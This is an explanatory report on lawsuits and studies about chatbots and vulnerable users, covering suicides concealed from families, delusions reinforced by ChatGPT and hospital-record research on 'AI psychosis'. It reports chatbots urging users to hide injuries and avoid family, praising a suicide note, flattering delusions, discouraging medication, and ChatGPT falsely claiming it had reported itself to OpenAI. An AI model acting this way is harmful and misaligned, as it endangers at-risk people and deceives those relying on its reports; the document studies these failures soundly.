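The January 2026 settlements covered Garcia's suit and four others, from Texas, Colorado and New York, and included Character.AI, its founders and Google. The notice in Garcia's case asked the court to pause the case while the parties completed the settlement documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Law360's page for the Peralta family's case, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, also lists news of the settlement. The terms were not available when the agreement became public.

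The cases settled, so no jury heard from Sewell's therapist, Juliana's teachers or the psychologist who saw J.F. Their testimony could have shown whether the children's troubles began before they used the app, and whether the adults around them had worries that the complaints leave out. A trial might also have established whether any person or automated system at Character.AI detected Juliana's 55 messages about suicide.

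Before the settlements, the company had announced that under-18s would lose access to open-ended chats from 24 November 2025. They could still use other features, including Stories, which the Kentucky Attorney General alleges contained explicit and romantic material. Soon after the change, CBS News reporters tested the app and easily got past the age limit. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could dismiss it and continue the conversation.

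Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement notice. *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) calls it the first case of its kind by a state. Newly unredacted parts of the complaint describe 2025 conversations, some allegedly with children, in which chatbots encouraged self-harm. Oberoi could not reproduce that behaviour in October 2026 (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026), which may mean that later safeguards had some effect.

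Character.AI's limits on minors may not outlast its bankruptcy. In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They asked that any sale include protections for children.

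## Suicidal thoughts told to ChatGPT and kept from family

Adam Raine, 16, Zane Shamblin, 23, and Sophie Rottenberg, 29, each told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts before they died by suicide in 2025. They gave their families a milder account or none. Age limits like Character.AI's would have covered only Raine.

Concealment here means telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts while hiding them from everyone else. A chatbot can aid concealment by discouraging the user from telling others or by helping to hide the signs. It may also aid concealment without doing either, if typing out the thoughts brings enough relief that the user no longer feels the need to tell a person.

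### What Adam Raine's parents saw

Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told the US Senate that the family had no idea Adam was suicidal or "struggling the way he was" (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Until his last weeks Adam talked optimistically about the future, most recently about a career in medicine. His friends knew him as a prankster and at first thought the news of his death was a prank. His parents wondered whether he had died by mistake. About a week later they got into his phone, looking for signs of bullying or trouble on social media.

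This supports his account, since people who had expected a suicide would probably not have searched for bullies. Adam's mother did know something was wrong. *Raine v. OpenAI*, the amended complaint by the parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, mentions that she had a difficult conversation with him about his mental health about two weeks before he died.

PolitiFact reports that Adam felt close to his brother, but in March he wrote to ChatGPT that his brother was only "friends with what I show him". ChatGPT agreed that the brother had met only the version of himself that Adam let him see, and added that it had seen everything and was still Adam's friend. The exchange doesn't show what his brother had noticed.

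### Adam's attempts to be noticed

The parents allege that Adam attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April 2025, and that he told ChatGPT nobody else knew. After the second attempt, he sent it a photograph of a visible injury and asked whether anyone would notice. ChatGPT replied that someone who knew him well might ask questions, and suggested how he could cover the injury. Adam then wrote that he had leaned towards his mother so that she would see the mark, and that she had said nothing.

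She may not have seen the injury. Adam knew what he was showing her, but she had no reason to look for one. A friend might have pointed this out and told him to tell her in words. ChatGPT instead told him that it had seen him, and that his pain was invisible to "the one person who should be paying attention".

On 27 March, after Adam's difficult conversation with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was wise for now to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. A few minutes later, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room "so someone finds it and tries to stop me". ChatGPT asked him not to and proposed making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". It also offered to help him think about who he could safely talk to, or to keep the matter between the two of them.

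OpenAI could argue that the chatbot asked Adam to put the object away as a safety measure. The complaint omits part of the reply, which might support that argument, and the full transcript is under seal. But the invitation that followed is hard to defend, because Adam wanted someone to stop him and the chatbot offered him a conversation in which nobody could. If he had left the object out, anyone in the house who found it would have understood what it meant.

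### The messages that OpenAI's system allegedly flagged

The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the last photograph Adam sent, hours before his death, scored zero for self-harm risk.

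It is unclear whether OpenAI's system recorded these scores at the time. The family probably did not have the company's internal records when it sued, so its lawyers may have generated the scores themselves by running the chats through OpenAI's moderation tool. In *Questions for the Record*, Matthew Raine (2025) said only that the family believed the system had been flagging the chats. Even if it had, OpenAI's employees may not have read them.

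The family puts more emphasis on a different count, in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reply that names a suicide hotline would presumably count as a mention. Some of the 1,275 may therefore come from the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence.

### OpenAI's defence on earlier risk factors

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI said that Adam had shown risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The complaint partly supports this, quoting Adam telling ChatGPT shortly before he died that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His despair at the time may have affected how he remembered his childhood. But by December 2024, about three months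 after he started using ChatGPT regularly, he had already written that he found the possibility of suicide calming, so his troubles probably did begin before he used the chatbot.

The defence that Adam had earlier suicidal thoughts is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT made a contented boy suicidal, but not to the charge that it made him harder to help. The replies about his mother came in his last three weeks, when he was in immediate danger, and earlier suicidal thoughts would have made such replies more dangerous. The defence is also awkward for OpenAI because, if the history comes mainly from what Adam typed, the company had a record of danger that his parents say they knew nothing about.

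In its filing, OpenAI also says that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to trusted people, who ignored his cries for help. This seems to contradict his message that only ChatGPT knew of his attempts. Both could be true if his other cries for help were like the one to his mother, which ChatGPT could recognise only because he had explained it. Or someone may have known more. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen’s misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, the company said its response included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances.

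OpenAI alleged that Adam Raine breached its terms by using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The allegation about permission looks doubtful, since his father's answers to senators suggest that his parents knew about ChatGPT and thought it was a homework helper. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the company was trying to find fault in everyone else. After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls that include alerts when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress, Carrier Management (2025) reports.

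### What Zane Shamblin's family noticed

Zane Shamblin's family saw many more warning signs than the Raines did. Most of what is known comes from his parents' amended complaint, Lanier Law Firm's *Shamblin v. OpenAI* (2026), which quotes his chats at length. In August 2023 he phoned his parents and told them he had once considered suicide in high school. When he came home for the holidays in late 2024, they could tell something was off. He didn't want to go to the gym with his father, and he had stopped cooking, which he used to love. That December he told his doctor he was having a hard time and received a prescription for antidepressants.

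He finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University in May 2025. When his parents checked on him, he said he was stressed by the difficult job market but was sending out plenty of applications. He told ChatGPT that he had not applied for jobs and did not want his family to find out. His story gave his parents a plausible reason for his low mood and suggested that a job would fix it. On 2 June he told the chatbot that he had thought about suicide every day for perhaps two months. Two days later he stopped answering his parents' calls.

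His family kept trying to reach him, and he reported many of their attempts to ChatGPT.

| Date (2025) | What happened between Zane and his family | What ChatGPT replied |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | He did not call or text his mother on her birthday, and felt guilty | He did not owe anyone his presence because of a date |
| 17 June | His parents sent the police to check on him | The check was "violating" |
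| 21 June | His father called and asked him to answer | Letting it ring was a "power move" |
| 4 July | His siblings and grandmother had written to him | It could help him write one short message, but his isolation was "a lifeboat" |

The police check came after Zane had stopped replying to his siblings as well. His roommate was away, and his parents could see from its location that his phone had not left the apartment for days. They watched the battery run down and called the police when it died. Officers broke down the door and found him at his computer in noise-cancelling headphones. He spoke to his parents by phone, which was the last time they heard his voice. By his own account to ChatGPT, he told them he hadn't done "anything dumb" and talked to the officers about video games.

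The check showed that he was alive and able to hold a friendly conversation. That could have reassured his parents, as could his text to his father the next day promising to call when he was ready. They knew about his earlier suicidal thoughts and had acted when they saw him withdraw, but they did not know that he was now thinking about suicide every day.

ChatGPT's offer to help him write a message on 4 July was one of its better replies. When he wrote more, it said it was letting a trained human take over. He asked whether it could do that, and it answered that it could not.

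### Zane's final conversation

Zane's last conversation with ChatGPT ran from about 11:35 pm on 24 July until 4:11 am. He told it he had written a note and intended to die that night. ChatGPT complimented the note, repeatedly said it loved him and asked whether he was ready. When he mentioned he would miss his younger brother's graduation, it replied that missing it was not failure but "just timing". When he asked himself why he was stalling, ChatGPT told him he wasn't stalling.

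CNN reports that ChatGPT first gave him a suicide hotline number about four and a half hours into the conversation, minutes before it ended. In those last minutes it also said several times that a human would take over, but nobody did, and its final message told him to rest easy.

The parents attached the transcript to their complaint, so readers can check the quotations in context. In it, ChatGPT plainly encourages the suicide that Zane had said was hours away. Zane also showed signs of doubt, as he kept putting off the suicide and raised a reason to live. His parents' lawyers say he was trying to talk himself out of it. They may be right, but no one can tell from the transcript what he would have done if ChatGPT had objected.

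After Zane's death, his roommate texted Zane's mother that he hoped the detective would look at Zane's ChatGPT history, because he had a feeling there was a lot in it. She had heard of ChatGPT only as a tool for schoolwork and résumés. The roommate had evidently guessed that Zane confided in it, but the complaint does not say when he guessed this.

Zane's history offers some evidence that a chatbot can replace a human confidant. In 2023, two months before he first used ChatGPT, he told his parents about suicidal thoughts he had had years earlier. In 2025 he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts but apparently did not tell his parents. However, most people would find past suicidal thoughts easier to talk about than a crisis they are still in.

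### Sophie Rottenberg and whether concealment needs encouragement

ChatGPT advised Adam and Zane to keep away from people who might have helped. It repeatedly advised Sophie Rottenberg to seek help, but she still hid how ill she was. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the case in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025).

Sophie was a public health analyst who had quit her job and climbed Kilimanjaro in the summer of 2024. That autumn she became anxious and slept badly, and her parents blamed job hunting. She used a widely shared prompt to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. Around early November she told it that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but did not want to because it would destroy her family. Harry urged her to reach out to someone immediately. At other times it recommended getting professional support,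 making a list of emergency contacts and limiting her access to anything she might use to harm herself.

She already had a human therapist, but told Harry that she was not being truthful with the therapist. She wrote that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to.

Her family was unusually well placed to notice. She had moved in with her parents, and her father, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her parents helped her find the therapist and took her to doctors for her physical symptoms. In the mornings they could tell she had been on her phone for a while, but it did not occur to them that she was spending hours with a chatbot. Even a glance at the screen might not have alarmed them, because she mostly used ChatGPT for things like recipes,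 cover letters and puppy names.

In December, Sophie did tell her parents that she was suicidal, but she said that it would pass and that they did not have to worry. She died in early February 2025, and her best friend found the chats that July. Her parents had known that she had suicidal thoughts, but not how severe they were. According to Reiley, the therapist had no idea. Reiley does not say whether anyone told the therapist what Sophie had told her parents.

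*She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death. She argues that without the chatbot, more of Sophie's distress would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, and Sophie might be alive. That is plausible, since a secret is harder to keep without an outlet. But people hid suicidal thoughts from therapists long before chatbots existed, often out of shame or fear of being sent to hospital, and Reiley suspects that both played a part here. Without the chatbot, Sophie might have told nobody. She also opened up to her parents about a month after it urged her to reach out, so its advice may have helped.

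Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, read the log for NPR. She thought ChatGPT had responded to Sophie's requests rather than her state of mind. In her view, when Sophie said she would not tell anyone, it should have explored why and helped her find a way to tell her therapist or parents. The criticism is fair, because Harry's advice to talk to someone was good in general but did not address her reasons for refusing.

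According to NPR, ChatGPT refused twice to write Sophie's suicide note, then wrote it when she asked a third time. In her essay, Reiley says instead that Sophie asked it to improve the note to minimise her parents' pain.

A chatbot can therefore help someone hide suicidal thoughts without encouraging secrecy, simply because it won't alert anyone. Sophie's therapist might have had her admitted to hospital after learning of her plan, which may be why Sophie never mentioned it in therapy. She could be honest with Harry because nothing would happen, but that also meant confiding in Harry could not bring anyone to help her. Requiring chatbots to report suicidal users would address this, but people like Sophie might then stop confiding in them.

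OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, is an attempt at a compromise. A user names someone who agrees to be contacted in a crisis. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide, it encourages the user to call that person, and a small team reviews the conversation. If the team sees a serious concern, the contact receives a short message without details of the chat. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins University, called the feature a small step in the right direction but noted that users could switch to an account with no contact.

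Someone determined to hide a crisis is unlikely to name a contact during it, and Sophie probably wouldn't have. But people can name one while they are well, and Zane's parents could already see his phone's location. They might have learned from an alert on 2 June what the police check two weeks later did not reveal.

### What others noticed in the 2026 lawsuits

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died on 2 July 2025. Her mother, Kristie, who lives in New Brunswick, alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) that the family had no idea how badly Alice was suffering. They knew some of her risk factors, including a high school diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, but she seemed to be settling into adult life.

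People closer to her noticed more. On her last day, a friend who knew Alice was having a difficult time was on her way to visit. The friend's bus pass had expired, so she offered to take a taxi, but Alice didn't want to inconvenience her and told her not to come. Hours later, Alice's partner asked the police to check on her, and they found her dead. The day before, ChatGPT had agreed with her that crisis lines could feel dangerous, but nothing in the complaint suggests that it told her to cancel the visit. She seems to have hidden the urgency from her friend without prompting, by giving a considerate excuse.

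The police found no family or emotional cause for the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in April 2026, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). This fits the lawyers' claim that conversations with ChatGPT changed a healthy boy. It would also fit if Mathias had hidden his distress well, as Adam's parents say their son did.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco are called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Zane's parents are part of that proceeding, and were the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law. Its lawyers expected the Habib suit, filed in October 2026 with two others, to join the proceeding. Sophie's parents chose not to sue, and Reiley has campaigned for regulation instead.

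If the Raine case goes to trial, lawyers could question witnesses about the people Adam said had ignored him and ask OpenAI whether anyone at the company saw his messages before he died.

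## Delusions spoken aloud: what families and employers heard in 2025

Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg shared their worst thoughts only with ChatGPT. Other users in 2025 told the people around them that they had overturned physics, broken the world's encryption or lost a lover who lived inside the software. Their relatives could tell that something was wrong without reading a chat log. Some confronted the user, and some called the police or drove to a hospital. But when a mother or brother expressed concern, the user often repeated it to the chatbot, which explained it away.

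### A father's two emergency calls

Alex Taylor, 35, of Port St. Lucie, Florida, was using AI to write a dystopian novel and wanted to build a chatbot that would mimic the human soul, his father Kent said in WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father has AI warning after son's deadly encounter*. He talked to a chatbot he named Juliet, and hundreds of their messages fill spiral-bound notebooks. He then came to believe that someone had killed her, according to Ground News' *How an Intimate Relationship with ChatGPT Led to a Man's Shooting*. Kent said his son had bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, which Futurism's *Suicide By Bot* describes as unmedicated by then.

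The website Suggest gives Kent's account of Alex's last day, 25 April 2025. Kent told Alex that the AI was "just an echo chamber", and Alex hit him in the face. Kent called 911. Alex then picked up a kitchen knife and said he meant to die when the police came, so Kent called again to warn them. While Kent waited outside, Alex typed to ChatGPT that he was dying that day and wanted to talk to Juliet. ChatGPT replied with crisis counselling resources. When the officers arrived, Alex charged at them with the knife and they shot him dead.

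Before the officers arrived, Kent had recognised the danger, called for help and told police what his son said he intended to do. He says they failed to follow protocol despite his warning. This is only his account, and officers have very little time when a man runs at them with a knife. The best chance to help Alex probably came earlier, when he was off his medication and mourning a chatbot. Those facts would have justified urgent psychiatric care whatever Juliet had written. Kent's remark about the echo chamber was accurate but unlikely to shake a delusion.

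### A hospital stay two months before a death

Christian Faith Madison, 29, died by suicide on 9 June 2025. Her family alleges that ChatGPT became her confidante, then her lover and finally her God, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die*. They allege it told her she had to die to fulfil a prophecy and would return in a purified form. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

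Madison had reportedly spent time in hospital about two months earlier. If so, somebody had recognised a crisis and clinicians had examined her. IBTimes UK did not report whether anyone there asked about ChatGPT, what follow-up she had, or whether she resumed the conversations when she got home. It is also unclear whether she told her family about the prophecy. Someone who expects to come back from death may sound calm or even joyful about it, so a relative who hears such a belief should treat it as a sign of suicide risk even if the person does not seem sad.

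### Eight days in Jacob Irwin's family

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old computer security worker in Wisconsin, is on the autism spectrum and had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis. He survived, so his case offers more detail about what a family can do. The main sources are his complaint, *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), and *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025). The Journal's reporter interviewed Irwin and his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, and read his exchanges with ChatGPT from 1 May.

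| Date (2025) | What his family saw or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | He told his mother that he had discovered how to travel faster than light, and wanted to gather the family to explain the dangers | He sent ChatGPT 467 messages that day and the next |
| Just before 24 May | Over dinner, his parents and sister asked how he had tested the theory | He said he had run everything by ChatGPT |
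| About 24 May | At his birthday party he paced and talked to himself, and his mother suggested that something was wrong | He told ChatGPT, which replied that he was "ascending" |
| 26 May | He was aggressive towards his sister, and his mother took him to an emergency room | He agreed to enter a psychiatric unit but signed himself out within a day |
| 27–28 May | His family restrained him in the car home, and an argument with his mother turned physical | A crisis team came, and doctors committed him until 12 June |
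| 28 June | He went back to the emergency room, believing he was a computer directed by AI | He stayed in hospital until 3 July |
| 25 July | He returned to hospital | He stayed until 26 August |

The complaint says that at the time of the party his family could not have known what was happening, because they did not know what ChatGPT was doing to him. This only partly matches the newspaper's account, in which he had already told them that ChatGPT had checked his theory. They apparently knew that a chatbot was involved, but not that it was calling his work one of the most robust systems of its kind ever proposed.

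The family was right to ask Irwin about testing. A physicist could have named an experiment or a colleague, but Irwin could name only the chatbot that had praised him. He was hardly sleeping by then and did not see his answer as a weakness.

Gajdosik took Irwin to hospital eight days after he announced the discovery, and few families would have moved faster. She may have come close to reaching him sooner. Irwin once told ChatGPT that a talk with his mother had "grounded" him, and it replied that she had looked at him as if he were still 12. After the party he asked it whether he was unwell, and it answered "Not by any clinical standard". He later told the newspaper that he would have gone to his mother for help if ChatGPT had confirmed his fears. This is his recollection, but the question in the log shows that he had doubts.

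His first admission failed because it was voluntary, so he could leave. Doctors had noted grandiose and paranoid thinking, and he told them he had to protect the truth he had found. According to the complaint, he spent a total of 63 days in hospital, but the stays for which it gives dates add up to about 57.

### How Allan Brooks came to doubt the chatbot

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario in his late forties, asked ChatGPT about pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. Within days, ChatGPT had persuaded him that he had invented a new mathematics in which numbers change over time. It soon told him that this mathematics could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. Brooks later gave up his belief without going to hospital.

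According to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, Brooks first sought an outside opinion by sending screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic. They presumably saw a friend with an exciting hobby, since his ideas did not yet sound dangerous and few people can judge new mathematics from a screenshot.

On 15 May Brooks began writing to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and experts across North America. One cryptographer sent him puzzles, then stopped replying. Nobody else answered. Brooks took the silence badly, and ChatGPT told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him. He started looking through the curtains for a black van before going outside. A short reply explaining why the theory was wrong might have helped him, but the recipients could not have known that, and they probably receive many strange claims.

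People who lived with Brooks or visited him noticed more. His 13-year-old son saw that he was withdrawn, and his youngest child said in tears, "I hate pi." His older brother came to the house and told him to snap out of it. On 19 May Brooks told ChatGPT about this and added that he was now playing the matter down to his brother. ChatGPT told him that he was not delusional, offered to write a simpler version of the story for his brother, and said the brother only needed to "see you're still you".

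That advice made an obvious warning sign harder to see. Brooks had been talking openly about his discovery, but afterwards his brother would have heard a milder account and might have thought the worst was over.

Brooks never trusted ChatGPT completely. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, according to his complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It always reassured him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's own safety tools on one of the conversations, of more than 200 messages. The tools rated 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique, Milton reports.

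Brooks also asked Google's Gemini, and its answer depended on how he worded the question. When he first presented the theory as his own discovery, Gemini replied that if it worked he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and described the case neutrally, as a hypothetical claim that might be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero. Brooks then spent half an hour copying each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that the discovery was false.

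The complaint describes only the second Gemini answer. Leaving out the first makes ChatGPT look worse by comparison and omits the detail most useful to anyone in the same position, because it shows that another chatbot is a poor check if the user asks it the same leading question. Brooks had also begun to lose faith by then, because he had written to dozens of junior researchers about a supposed message from aliens and none had answered.

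When he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, it claimed to have done so, but OpenAI confirmed that it had no such function. He wrote to the company himself and got several automatic replies before a support worker acknowledged a critical failure in its safeguards.

### What changed at work

Brooks's is the only lawsuit discussed here in which anyone describes colleagues noticing a change. He worked remotely, but Milton reports that they could tell something was going on. His performance was slipping and he had used up a week of holiday. He sidestepped their questions. He kept his job until he resigned at the end of 2025 to work for the Human Line support group.

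| Person | Job | Change at work | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | Recruiter for construction companies, working remotely | Weaker performance and a week of holiday gone | Colleagues asked questions |
| Jacob Irwin | Computer security for local governments and police agencies | No public account before he entered hospital | He lost the job, for reasons nobody has published |
| Hannah Madden | Account manager at a technology company | She resigned | No public account |
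| Rita Chesterton | Official at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania | No public account before her breakdown | She has been on leave since |

Hannah Madden, 32, of North Carolina, began using ChatGPT for work in 2024. In June 2025 she started asking it about spirituality outside working hours, according to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025). Her lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, alleges that ChatGPT convinced her that she was not human and pushed her to quit her job and run up debt. Her manager would have received an ordinary resignation and may not have heard any delusional reason for it. If she did explain it in spiritual terms, the manager might have wondered about her health or assumed she was changing careers.

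Her parents were more alarmed and sent the police to check on her (Bellan and Silberling, 2025, *ChatGPT told them they were special*). ChatGPT advised her to reject the officers' help and offered to imagine a "protective field" with her. As in the police visit to Zane Shamblin in June, the officers found an adult who did not want them there. When doctors committed her to psychiatric care on 29 August 2025, she had no job and owed $75,000. It isn't clear how long after the police visit this was, or whether the visit led to it.

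Rita Chesterton's colleagues had even less warning. According to Blackburn's (2026) account of her lawsuit, *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions*, she exchanged 1,600 chats with ChatGPT over nine days, many of them at night. Her delusions became obvious days later, as she was leaving for a holiday in Mexico. Friends and family heard her ideas about autism and doubted them. During her breakdown, she threatened to kill people around her. Her college may have learned that she was ill only when she did not return to work.

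The public record on what employers noticed is thin for several reasons, and it doesn't show that they noticed nothing. These episodes developed quickly. Brooks's took about three weeks, and Irwin was in hospital little more than a week after the announcement, so a monthly meeting with a manager could have missed them. Remote work leaves colleagues with only emails and calls to judge from. An employer that publicly discusses a worker's mental health also risks a lawsuit. The complaints are also biased, because lawyers need to show that the client lost income but gain little from asking whether a supervisor noticed something in May.

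People with no duty to look after someone can still expose a delusion by checking the work it produced. Joe Alary, a man in his fifties from the Toronto area, spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that he believed would lead to a grand theory of physics. His therapist called the police because he sounded manic, and he entered a psychiatric ward. He still believed in the project when he came out. His doctors had prescribed mood stabilisers, but he refused them after the chatbot validated his doubts about them. He then hired programmers in the United States to build an interface. When they opened his files, they found only meaningless blocks of pseudo-code, and he soon gave up the project, Milton reports.

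### An engineer who told his managers

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, in 2021 to see whether it produced hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient, or able to feel. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this, The Washington Post reported that June. Google reviewed the claim and told him that the evidence did not support it. He looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA, contacted people outside the company and published a transcript of his conversations with it. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, then dismissed him in July 2022.

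Lemoine's case is borderline, and calling his belief a delusion would go too far. He harmed nobody, no diagnosis is public, and he described his belief as partly religious. There is also no agreed test for whether a chatbot can feel, whereas a theory about how to break encryption can be tested by trying it.

Lemoine's case is still the clearest example of how an employer can respond. He told The New York Times that people at Google had questioned his sanity and asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist recently. If his account is right, the company considered both that he might be ill and that he might be wrong, but in the end it acted on the breach of confidentiality. Employers have rules about secrets but usually none about what their staff may believe, so a worker who is seriously ill but breaks no rule could go unnoticed for longer.

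### Whether the illness came first

A chatbot might worsen an existing illness, or it might start one in a person who was well. The early signs would differ between the two cases.

| | The chatbot amplifies an illness | The chatbot starts one |
|---|---|---|
| History | Earlier episodes or treatment, or weeks of gradual change | No earlier trouble |
| Order of events | Lost sleep or strange ideas, then heavy chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use, then lost sleep and strange ideas |
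| What a relative could notice first | A change in the person | Long hours on the phone by someone who otherwise seems well |
| When the chatbot is gone | The illness continues until something treats it | The belief should fade |

When someone has a first episode of psychosis after heavy chatbot use, it is hard to establish which began first. Psychosis often develops gradually before anyone diagnoses it, and during that time a person may sleep badly, withdraw and see special meaning in ordinary things. Someone at that stage might talk to a chatbot all night because they are already becoming ill, and their family would notice the phone use before the illness.

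Both could also be partly right. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's flattery and false statements to contribute to delusions. If so, a person with a mild vulnerability might have stayed well without the chatbot.

### The search of hospital records

The largest American study so far supports amplification more than initiation. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They used a program to find notes from December 2022 to April 2026 that contained words related to AI, and kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the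 notes and sorted the 73 remaining patients into three groups:

- 28 whose psychosis had become worse with chatbot use, which the researchers called AI psychosis
- 17 who had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral users and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. This difference alone does not show that chatbots can make healthy people psychotic, because the researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 cases. They classed it as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases and as the object of the delusion in six, and could not categorize the remaining case.

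The patients' histories explain much of the difference. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 had a history of psychiatric hospital stays. Seventeen were in a first psychotic episode, so at least 14 of those 17 must have had a history of medication and at least five a history of hospital stays. If the records count only treatment before the episode, most of these 17 people already had a mental illness before they first became psychotic. A relative would probably have known about the earlier depression or anxiety and might have mistaken the first signs of psychosis for its return.

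The study has weaknesses that affect this question. Clinicians recorded chatbot use only if they asked about it or the patient brought it up, and they may ask more often when someone has a first, unexplained psychotic episode. The categories come from a theory that nobody has validated clinically, and the raters agreed on 83% of cases. Someone who had slept badly for a week before opening ChatGPT could count as an amplifier case or as previously healthy, depending on how the doctor described that week. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but Bergson and colleagues accept that their design cannot show that the model caused them.

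In an earlier search of this kind, published in November 2025, the Danish researchers Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard looked for harm from chatbots in the records of a large psychiatric service. One of them, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Such records are useful for finding patients whose illness became worse, but much less useful for testing whether chatbots make healthy people ill, because everyone in them is already a patient.

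Both searches would also miss people like Brooks, who had no diagnosis and recovered at home, so he would not appear in psychiatric records. Hospital studies may therefore overstate the share of cases in which a chatbot amplified an existing illness.

### Published cases of a first psychosis

Individual case reports give the order of events in more detail. In each of these four cases, something other than the chatbot could also explain the illness.

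| Patient | Other possible causes | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26, California | Severe lack of sleep, stimulant medication, treated depression and anxiety | Told her she was not crazy to think she could reach her dead brother |
| Man in his thirties, London | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then about five hours' sleep in six nights | Affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and discouraged antipsychotic medication |
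| Man, 19 | Already in treatment for a first psychotic episode | He spent most evenings with it after treatment began |
| Girl, 13, London | Fever and signs of infection, with no sleep for a week | Suggested that she had supernatural powers |

The Californian woman's case comes closest to one that a chatbot started. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania who first used GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. During another sleepless night, she pressed it for a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. It warned her that it could not replace him but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared with medication, and she went home after seven days.

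Her relapse three months later weakens the case that the chatbot caused her psychosis. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the same delusion about her brother came back after a trip during which she slept little. She had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Sleep and medication seem to have mattered at least as much as the chatbot's flattery, though she was using ChatGPT heavily both times, so nobody can separate the causes. Pierre and colleagues conclude only that a first psychosis can emerge during heavy chatbot use.

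The London man had no psychiatric history. His partner and a friend brought him to an emergency department after about a week of strange behaviour. His partner knew about his long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes drugs as the more likely cause of his psychosis and the chatbot's contribution as speculative.

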